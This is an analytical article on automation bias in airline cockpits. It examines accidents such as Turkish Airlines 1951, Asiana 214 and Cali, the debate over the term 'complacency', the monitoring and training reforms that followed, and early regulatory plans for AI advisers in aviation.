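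The aircraft had two radio altimeters. The autothrottle normally used the left one, while the autopilot flying the approach used the right one. The left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet, but the system treated this as valid, so the autothrottle did not switch to the other altimeter. When the crew started down towards the runway with the flaps partly extended, the autothrottle responded as if the aircraft was about to touch down and moved the thrust levers to idle. The mode label changed to RETARD, which normally appears only below 27 feet. The autopilot had the correct height and kept following the glide path, raising the nose as the speed fell.

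The first officer was flying. He was still training on airline routes, so the captain was also his instructor, and a safety pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 | 175 | The aircraft lined up with the runway, above the glide path |
| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 | 168 | The crew started the descent, RETARD appeared and the thrust levers moved to idle |
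| 10:24:36 | Not given | Not given | The safety pilot mentioned a radio altimeter failure and the captain agreed |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | The aircraft reached the glide path |
| About 10:25:04 | 1,000 | Over 159 | The captain called "1000" and the crew continued |
| 10:25:10 | 900 | 158 | The crew selected full landing flap, and soon afterwards a speed of 144 knots |
| 10:25:17 | Not given | Not given | The captain began the landing checklist |
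| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | The speed fell below the selected value |
| 10:25:38 | Not given | 126 | The box around the airspeed turned amber and flashed |
| 10:25:47 | 460 | About 107 | The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the first officer pushed the column and thrust levers forward |
| 10:25:50 | Not given | Not given | A pilot switched off the autothrottle, with the levers back at idle |
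| 10:25:56 | About 350 | Not given | A pilot moved the levers to full thrust |
| 10:26:02 | 0 | Not given | The flight recorder stopped |

The crew expected idle thrust for about the first 75 seconds of the descent because the controller had brought them in close to the runway and above the glide path, so they had to lose height and speed together. To catch the fault in that time, they would have had to notice that the thrust stayed low when it should have risen. RETARD was the only indication that pointed directly to the wrong autothrottle mode, and Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens had found that pilots rarely notice a mode label that is out of place.

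The crew knew that an altimeter was faulty, but neither their manuals nor their training explained that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that they could not have been expected to work out the danger from the signs they had. Their failure to connect the altimeter with the thrust was therefore due to a gap in knowledge rather than automation bias.

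The crew's conduct in the last 24 seconds before the stall warning is harder to excuse. The speed fell by about 37 knots, and both pilots' displays showed it. When the captain called "500 feet", the same display showed a speed of about 125 knots. All three pilots were busy with the landing checklist, which they should have finished by 1,000 feet. They had spent nine seconds trying to set the speed brakes, because the altimeter fault had also triggered a speed brake warning light, and the safety pilot was telling the cabin crew to prepare for landing. The airline's procedures required the captain to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet, which would have given the crew time to deal with these problems.

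The autothrottle also undid the first attempt to recover. The first officer had pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward when the captain took control, and the autothrottle pulled them back to idle in about a second. Nine seconds passed between the stall warning and full thrust. Simulator tests showed that immediate full thrust would have saved the aircraft. Once stalled, it needed 500 to 800 feet of altitude to recover and had no more than 450.

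The Dutch Safety Board wrote that the pilots' distractions "may well indicate a great reliance" on automated systems, but the evidence for this is indirect. The crew may have stopped watching the speed because they had left it to the autothrottle, which would be an omission error. They may also have been too busy to watch it, as a crew working the throttles by hand might have been. A pilot who had closed the throttles himself would have known that he had to open them again, which favours reliance as the explanation.

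Investigators had better evidence of what the pilots believed on Asiana Airlines Flight 214, because all three pilots in the cockpit survived. On 6 July 2013, their Boeing 777 was too high on a visual approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster, but the aircraft began to climb because it was below the altitude set on the control panel, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. The autothrottle then changed to HOLD, a mode in which it doesn't control speed. None of the three pilots noted the change in the mode label on the display.

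The crew then nearly restored the automatic speed control by accident. According to the NTSB, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode if both flight directors had been off at the same moment. The pilots switched each one off at some point, but never had both off together. At 500 feet, the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute with the throttles still at idle, and the crew should have abandoned the approach. The pilot monitoring called "speed" at 90 feet, about 20 seconds later at that rate of descent, when the airspeed had fallen to 110 knots. He added thrust, but the tail struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

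The pilot flying told investigators that he had expected the autothrottle to maintain speed. This is direct evidence of reliance, which the Turkish Airlines investigators lacked, although pilots can misremember their reasons, as those in the false-fire experiment did. GBH's *NTSB* (2014) reports Asiana's argument that the pilot's belief was reasonable and that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to maintain speed in HOLD. The NTSB named the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed among the causes, but it also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training did not explain the system well enough. Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, said the crew relied too much on systems they did not fully understand. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB*, he also says that good design should minimise surprises.

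Reliance and misunderstanding are difficult to separate here. A pilot who thinks the autothrottle always protects the speed has less reason to watch the speed, and will watch it least in HOLD, the mode where the autothrottle doesn't protect it. Explaining HOLD to him would probably help more than telling him to trust automation less.

### A wrong beacon near Cali

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was descending along a valley towards Cali. The controller offered a more direct approach to a different runway. The crew accepted, which left them little time to prepare. They decided to fly straight to a beacon called Rozo, which their chart identified by the letter R. When they entered R in the flight management system (FMS), the first beacon on the list was Romeo, near Bogotá and more than 100 miles away. They selected it without verifying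 the course, and the autopilot turned the aircraft left, towards the mountains.

The map display showed the new course, and the crew could have checked it against the chart and the ground beacons. They soon realised they were off their route and turned back to the right, but they kept descending, and high ground now lay between them and the valley. The ground proximity warning system (GPWS) sounded about 12 seconds before impact. The pilots applied full thrust and pulled up but did not retract the speed brakes, which reduced the aircraft's ability to climb. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

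The Colombian investigators blamed poor planning of the approach and inadequate use of automation. They also found that the crew should have abandoned the approach and gone back to basic radio navigation when the flight management system (FMS) became confusing. The FMS contributed because its database did not list Rozo under the letter shown on the chart, and because it removed the intermediate points from the display when the crew chose a direct course.

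The crew's mistake began as a programming error, since the autopilot flew exactly the course they had entered. It became automation bias when they let the aircraft follow that course without checking it against anything else. This case differs from the thunderstorm experiment, in which the computer recommended a poor route, although a hurried pilot might take the first name on a list as a recommendation.

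### When automation hands over or fights back

The crew of Air France Flight 447 knew that the automation had stopped flying the aircraft, although the accident is often cited as an example of too much trust in automation. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of the Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. Because the speed readings disagreed, the aircraft disconnected the autopilot and autothrust and sounded an alert. The pilot flying raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

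Long hours of automated flight may have left the pilots unprepared to fly by hand at high altitude. That is a problem of skill and surprise, and it can arise even in a pilot who distrusts the automation's displays. The French investigators thought that the pilot might have followed the flight director's bars, which would be closer to automation bias. The bars disappeared and reappeared several times, and sometimes showed nose-up commands.

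The crew of Lion Air Flight 610 worked against the automation rather than following it. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on their Boeing 737 MAX wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down in response. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, so the crew couldn't have chosen to rely on it. MCAS used data from a single sensor without comparing it with data from the sensor on the other side.

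A general warning against trusting automation would not have helped the Lion Air crew or the crews at Überlingen, Mount Salak and Karachi.

### Does "complacency" explain an accident?

Investigators use several terms for reliance on automation. The NTSB wrote of "over-reliance" in the China Airlines and Scandinavian cases, and KNKT wrote of "automation complacency" in the Sriwijaya case. These terms have no fixed meaning across agencies, so we would learn little about how often crews were complacent from counting them in accident reports.

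The Dutch Safety Board also cautions against hindsight, because people who know a flight ended badly start looking for bad decisions that could explain it. The Board cites Flight Safety Foundation research showing that many landings follow approaches that don't fully meet the criteria for a stabilised approach, particularly on completed checklists and engine thrust. Crews tend to keep judging whether they can still land safely, and they nearly always can. The captain's decision to continue below 1,000 feet therefore probably looks more reckless now than it did at the time.

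Dekker and Hollnagel made a more basic objection in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), which uses complacency as its main example. They argue that such terms replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem into measurable parts. Suppose an investigator says that a crew missed the falling speed because they were complacent. If the only evidence of complacency is that they missed the falling speed, the explanation is circular. It also can't be disproved, because any crew who miss something will count as complacent. Their third objection is that people apply these terms to situations far from the ones in which researchers developed them. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study what people do than guess at their states of mind.

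Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 with a paper defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as scientific concepts. They argue that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physical signs and people's own ratings, and that the concepts are distinct from performance. For instance, a person may trust an aid heavily and still perform well if the aid happens to be right. The paper cites many experiments that use these measures to predict how people will perform under different conditions.

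The reply is convincing for experiments. Researchers can randomly give some people an aid, compare how often each group detects the same faults, and record where they look. Such experiments could find that automation does not worsen monitoring, so the claim that it does can be disproved. Skitka's comparison of students with and without an aid meets this standard, as does the comparison of general aviation pilots with and without an EICAS.

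But an accident investigator usually has none of these measurements. The Sriwijaya investigators had no eye tracking, no interview and no recording of the captain, and couldn't know how the same pilots would have monitored without an autothrottle. Calling the pilots complacent adds little to the finding that they didn't notice the levers. Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circularity therefore holds for many accident reports, though not for the best experiments. Those experiments make it more plausible that complacency contributed to an accident, but they can't show that it did in a particular cockpit.

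Dekker (2009) examined the Turkish Airlines crew for the Dutch investigation in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation into accident of TK1951*. The Board's final account is useful even to readers who reject the idea of complacency, because it sets out what the pilots expected, what the displays showed and what each pilot was doing when the speed fell. An airline can act on each of these, for example by having crews finish the checklist earlier, but it is harder to act on a finding that pilots were complacent.

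### What the 2013 working group counted

*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) is the best-known attempt to use a larger collection of cases to see whether problems recur. The working group had 34 members from the FAA, airlines, manufacturers, pilots' organisations and universities, including Sarter and Woods. It produced 29 findings and 18 recommendations. AIN's *Working Group Outlines Recommendations for Human-automation Interaction* (2014) traces the group's origins to the period after the Cali accident.

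The group combined reports of accidents and major incidents with pilots' confidential reports to ASRS, observations of ordinary flights from Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA), and interviews with manufacturers, airlines and training organisations. It sorted the events into categories such as mode selection errors, FMS programming errors, failures to cross-check and pilots' confidence in automated systems, and analysed which problems tended to occur together.

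The group found its ASRS reports by searching for keywords connected with automation, which favors reports in which automation matters. The share that involve a mode error therefore can't be used to estimate how common mode errors are among all incidents. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection also applies to categories such as confidence in automation, since someone had to decide from a written account how confident the pilots were. The counts are more useful for showing which kinds of problem recur across several sources, because the sources have different weaknesses.

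The LOSA flights partly make up for the limits of studying accidents alone, because observers record what crews do when nothing goes wrong. The group also reported two findings that accidents alone would not have shown. Pilots regularly reduce risk, including by dealing with equipment malfunctions, and automated systems have contributed significantly to the airlines' safety record.

### The flights that no one investigates

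Accident reports don't cover flights on which the crew caught the failure in time. They also omit flights on which the automation prevented an accident after the crew stopped paying attention, such as when an autothrottle kept a distracted crew at the right speed.

The Dutch investigators found that the Turkish aircraft's two radio altimeters had disagreed at some point on 148 of its last 1,143 flights, or 13 percent. On each of the two days before the crash, its autothrottle had wrongly gone into RETARD mode on approach, and the crew had landed safely. At Heathrow, the crew switched off the autothrottle after four seconds.

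At Damascus, the autothrottle stayed in RETARD mode for 94 seconds before the crew switched it off, about as long as in the accident. When the thrust levers moved forward, the aircraft was at 1,400 feet and its speed was 16 knots below the selected value, almost as far below target as the accident aircraft's speed was when its airspeed box began to flash. The Damascus crew then switched the autothrottle back on, and it went into RETARD again ten seconds later. They may not have been monitoring much better than the accident crew at first, but they had started with a lot of spare speed and had more height in which to recover.

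The Dutch Safety Board learned of four more cases later in 2009, at Sydney, Schiphol, Calgary and Salzburg. Each time, the pilots took over within ten seconds and lost no more than 4 knots below the selected speed. These crews probably had an advantage, because Boeing had warned airlines about the fault a week after the crash.

Counting the accident, the crew recovered in six of seven cases. These cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate. Even if they were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 0.4 to 58 percent. They aren't a random sample, because an accident always attracts attention and a brief loss of speed usually doesn't. In 2004, Boeing had reviewed two earlier cases, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet, and decided after statistical analysis and simulator tests that pilots would have enough warning to recover. Most crews evidently did, but the decision made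 the safety of the approach depend on pilots noticing the problem.

Pilots' reports did not show how often the radio altimeter fault occurred. Turkish Airlines cockpit crews submitted 550 safety reports in 2008, none of them about radio altimeters or an unexpected RETARD mode. The crews in the two incidents shortly before the crash didn't report them because the fault disappeared on the ground and did not recur on the flight home.

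Flight recordings can reveal incidents that pilots had not reported. At another airline, pilots had reported four approaches on which a false radio height disconnected the autopilots of one aircraft. After the Schiphol crash, the airline searched that aircraft's recorded data and found 17 more such incidents. These searches can show how often a system fails and how quickly crews respond, but not whether a slow crew trusted the system, misunderstood it or were looking at something else.

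## What did airlines, manufacturers and regulators change?

Airlines now give the second pilot defined monitoring duties, US rules require training in those duties, and some aircraft can respond to a warning without the pilot. It is hard to say how much these changes have reduced automation bias, because airlines usually made several at once without a comparison group, and accidents are too rare to show the effect of a single procedure.

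### Procedures for checking the automation and each other

Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". In 2003, the FAA began to favour "pilot monitoring" in its guidance. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, quotes the agency's explanation that it makes more sense to describe pilots "by what they are doing rather than by what they are not". The new name makes monitoring a job in its own right, but changing the name doesn't train pilots to do it. Dismukes and Berman's 2010 study still found frequent monitoring lapses.

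The FAA later gave airlines more detailed advice, first in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) and then in *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular on controlling and checking an aircraft's path and speed. Under the 2022 guidance, the pilot flying still has the job of flying the aircraft when the autopilot is on, and should hand over control before starting anything distracting. The pilot monitoring should point out a deviation, then suggest a correction, then take control if the other pilot doesn't respond. At many airlines, the pilot monitoring takes control after two unanswered challenges. This could help first officers who hesitate to correct a captain, but only if they have noticed the problem.

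Procedures can also interfere with monitoring. One airline required a passenger announcement as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, when controllers were likely to be giving the crew new altitudes and radio frequencies. The FAA reports that the airline dropped the announcement because it distracted one pilot at that point.

Mode call-outs are meant to stop pilots overlooking changes in the mode labels. According to the FAA, some airlines found that calling out every change worked well until crews got busy and stopped doing it. Pilots told Sarter that constant call-outs also led crews to say the words without thinking about them. One airline required pilots approaching an assigned altitude to call out both the current and assigned altitudes in full, but observers on its flights found that almost nobody did.

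Some airlines now require fewer call-outs, for example only for unexpected changes or during critical phases of flight. This saves effort, but pilots must first recognise that a change is unexpected. Pilots in the San Francisco to Los Angeles experiment rarely did, so a rule that covers only unexpected changes might fail when the crew most need it.

Some airlines use a procedure called "confirm, activate, monitor, intervene" for entries in the flight management system (FMS). One pilot makes the entry and the other confirms it before it takes effect. Both then watch what the aircraft does and step in if it doesn't respond as expected. The FAA cites a sample, published by IATA in 2015, in which pilots failed to notice 44 percent of errors in FMS entries. The sample doesn't show how many of those errors the procedure would have caught.

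Crews can also check whether the computer's answer is plausible, for example by comparing its descent point with their own rough calculation. The check won't reveal a small error, but it needs no second computer and gives the pilot something specific to compare, unlike the constant "Verify" prompt that made no difference to Skitka's students. The FAA suggests looking for other sources if the numbers disagree at the gate, and making a simpler, more cautious choice if they disagree close to the descent point.

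Stabilised-approach limits deal with crews who are too rushed to monitor. By a set height, often 1,000 feet, the aircraft must be on the right path at the right speed, with its flaps, landing gear and thrust set for landing. Otherwise the crew must abandon the approach. Crews who obey the limit avoid a difficult judgement close to the ground, but Berman saw crews continue past it on eight of the 60 flights he observed.

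To shut down an engine, one pilot typically touches the lever and names the engine, and the other confirms the choice before the lever moves. This should catch a pilot who reaches for the wrong lever. It protects less well against a false fire message, which both pilots may believe, unless the second pilot has to name another sign of fire before agreeing.

### What must US airlines teach?

The FAA published rules in 2013 that required airlines to improve their training in monitoring and manual flying. According to PBS, a 2009 crash near Buffalo was part of the reason, and airlines had until 2019 to comply.

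| Measure | Status for US airlines |
|---|---|
| A pilot at the controls who isn't flying must carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual | Binding |
| Training in pilot monitoring, stall recovery, unreliable airspeed, and manually flown departures and arrivals | Binding |
| Particular call-outs, FMS entry procedures and plausibility checks | FAA advice |
| Manual flying on ordinary flights | FAA advice |
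| A particular way of scanning the instruments | No agreed standard |

The 2022 circular is not binding, and airlines can meet the rules in other ways. But the monitoring rule refers to each airline's own manual, so pilots must follow any recommended monitoring duty that their airline writes into it.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016) reviewed 19 airline simulator training plans and found that only five specifically mentioned pilot monitoring, according to the Press Herald. The deadline was still three years away, so the finding shows how much airlines had left to do, not that they had broken the rule.

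The DOT Office of Inspector General also examined manual flying in the same audit, citing an FAA estimate that crews use automation for 90 percent of flight time. In January 2013, the FAA had encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but at the time of the audit it had not evaluated whether they did.

The 2022 guidance is more specific, recommending that airlines encourage pilots to sometimes fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, using different combinations of autopilot, flight director and autothrottle. It leaves the captain to decide when conditions are suitable. The FAA advises against monthly quotas unless scientific evidence supports them. The agency also wants pilots tested on more than the last few miles of an approach, when the aircraft is lined up and ready to land. One suggested exercise is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without flight directors,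 autothrust or help from a controller.

That exercise makes the pilot plan the descent as well as move the controls. Casner and colleagues found that pilots had more trouble with planning and navigation than with handling the aircraft, so a pilot who hand-flies while the FMS does the navigation may be practising the wrong skill. *Cognitive Skill Degradation Phase III* (2024), a Honeywell report for the FAA, proposes continual reinforcement and training in self-assessment as potential remedies.

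Some of the FAA's advice is probably too demanding. Like the UK regulator, it recommends that pilots monitor the instruments with the autopilot on just as they would when flying by hand, which Jarvis considers unrealistic. Airlines can more easily follow its advice to teach what each autothrottle mode does to the aircraft's speed and to rehearse sensor faults that give the automation false data. Crews with that training would have been better prepared for the faulty altimeter at Schiphol and the HOLD mode at San Francisco.

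### Teaching pilots where to look

Sarter held three discussion groups in 2021 with twelve airline pilots, instructors, designers and safety experts, as part of her research for the FAA. The participants reported that airlines seldom teach visual scanning as a subject. Instructors tend to assume that new pilots already know how to scan, and to help only those who struggle. When they do teach it, they often just teach pilots to follow the flight director, and one participant said that "it becomes a stare and not a scan". Training also concentrates on the pilot flying, though a good scan is more useful to the pilot monitoring.

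The twelve participants are too few to represent the industry, and they spoke before the FAA issued its 2022 circular. But their explanation for the gap is plausible. An airline that adds five training days takes on a cost that its competitors don't, so several participants wanted the FAA to make more training compulsory. A rule would need to specify what to teach, however, and little research compares different ways of scanning.

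Eye tracking may help, because an instructor sitting behind the pilots can't see where they look. Qantas was the first airline to build an eye tracker into a full simulator, for the Boeing 787. In a 2021 experiment that Sarter describes, seven airline pilots received feedback on their own scanning and studied the eye movements of very accurate pilots. Their monitoring and flying improved compared with seven pilots who had no such help. The pilots flew the test approach manually, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would help a pilot notice the automation doing something wrong. The one-hour NASA monitoring course did include automation problems, but the study of it had no comparison group.

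### Displays, alerts and certification

On most airliners, pilots select a mode or target on a panel below the windscreen, but the main flight display shows what the automation has accepted. Participants told Sarter that pilots tend to watch the panel as they turn the knob and don't always check the display afterwards. Newer aircraft have a vertical situation display that draws the planned descent from the side, so a pilot can see that the aircraft will be too high instead of working it out from several numbers. This helps more directly than a mode label because the pilot can see that the aircraft isn't descending without knowing what VNAV ALT means.

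Low-speed alerts are a backup for crews who have stopped watching the airspeed. The crew at Schiphol didn't react to the flashing box around the airspeed. Some Boeing 737s now also have a spoken low-airspeed alert, which a pilot can hear while reading a checklist. An earlier alert gives the crew more time to add thrust, but it will also sound more often when the pilot already has the speed under control.

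Certification rules now cover crew error as well as equipment failure. Since 2013, the FAA has required the equipment that pilots use in new airliner designs to behave predictably and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help the crew manage errors that manufacturers can reasonably expect. European rules are similar. These requirements are binding, but they don't require airlines to modify older aircraft, which can stay in service for decades.

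### Boeing's and Airbus's approaches

Airbus and Boeing disagree about how far the aircraft should limit the pilot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes Airbus's limits as "hard" and Boeing's as "soft". In normal operation, an Airbus computer won't carry out a control input that would stall or overstress the aircraft. A Boeing aircraft warns the pilot or resists the input, but a determined pilot can override it.

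Airbus and Boeing do differ, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. In the statements of principle that Kahn and colleagues reproduce, Airbus also says automation should not work against the pilot unless absolutely necessary for safety, and Boeing also says its systems should tolerate errors. The manufacturers don't always follow their principles, as with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX.

Hard limits protect against dangerous control inputs, whatever the reason for them, including a wrong automated cue. But they depend on sensors, so when Air France Flight 447 lost reliable speed readings, it also lost the protection that normally prevents a stall. Hard limits also can't stop a pilot from shutting down a healthy engine or following a wrong route. Soft limits leave pilots free to act when the computer is wrong, but they rely on pilots to interpret warnings correctly under pressure.

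The thrust levers on a Boeing move when the autothrottle changes the thrust, while those on most Airbus aircraft stay still. One pilot told Sarter that with a hand on the levers he could feel the power change almost before the instruments showed a deviation. This feedback is useful, but the levers moved in the Turkish Airlines and Sriwijaya accidents, and the crews did not respond in time.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. Both manufacturers' aircraft have good safety records, which supports that view. The records don't show which approach causes less automation bias, because the aircraft also differ in age, routes and operators.

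### When should the aircraft respond by itself?

Most of these changes help a crew check the automation, but the alternative is to let the aircraft act, so that its safety no longer depends on the crew's response. Airbus did this for collision avoidance, starting with the A380 in 2009. When TCAS issues a resolution advisory, the autopilot stays on and flies the manoeuvre. If the autopilot is off, the flight director shows the pilot how to fly it. On other aircraft, the pilot normally has to disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand.

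An autopilot that began the manoeuvre after one second, instead of the five seconds allowed for a pilot, would gain about 100 feet of vertical separation. It should also avoid the weak responses common in the European radar study.

Some military aircraft go further and take control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. Since 2014, some F-16 fighters have had an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness and couldn't have responded to a warning.

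The system avoids annoying pilots by waiting until almost the last moment to act, which would be harder in an airliner. The height needed to pull out of a shallow dive is roughly proportional to 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the force of the pull-up in multiples of gravity. At the same speed and angle, an airliner pulling 2 g needs about four times as much height as a fighter pulling 5 g. The system would have to act earlier, when the crew might still be about to turn away or land. False satellite positions are another danger, because the system might act on a warning that a pilot would recognise as false.

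A simple calculation shows when an automatic response is worthwhile. Suppose a proportion *p* of a system's commands are genuine. Automating the response raises the share of genuine commands that the aircraft follows properly by *g*, and the share of false ones it follows by *k*. If following a genuine command prevents harm *L* and following a false one costs *c*, automation is better when:

*pgL* > (1 − *p*)*kc*

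Collision avoidance meets this condition easily. Pilots often respond poorly, so *g* is large, and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm. An engine fire message is different because nearly every pilot in the 1998 experiment obeyed a false one, so an automatic shutdown would hardly change how often the engine stopped. Getting crews to check the message first would help more.

Automatic responses don't remove automation bias. A pilot who has never flown an RA by hand may respond badly when the automatic function is out of service, so airlines need to keep training pilots for that.

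### Applying the lessons to AI

Regulators have begun to adapt these ideas to AI. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team, and address both human factors and how developers build and test the AI. Airlines did not have to follow the proposal.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety is also a plan, not a regulation. It recommends introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and treating it as a tool for which people remain responsible. It also distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterwards. This matters for automation bias because what a pilot has learned about a system's weaknesses could go out of date if the system keeps changing.

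The certification rules apply to an AI adviser built into a new airliner's cockpit as they do to an autopilot, so its behaviour must be predictable and the crew must be able to intervene. A manufacturer may find this harder to show for a system that learned from data than for one whose engineers wrote every rule. Testing the adviser only when its advice is correct wouldn't be enough, as the results with Sarter and Schroeder's icing aid showed.
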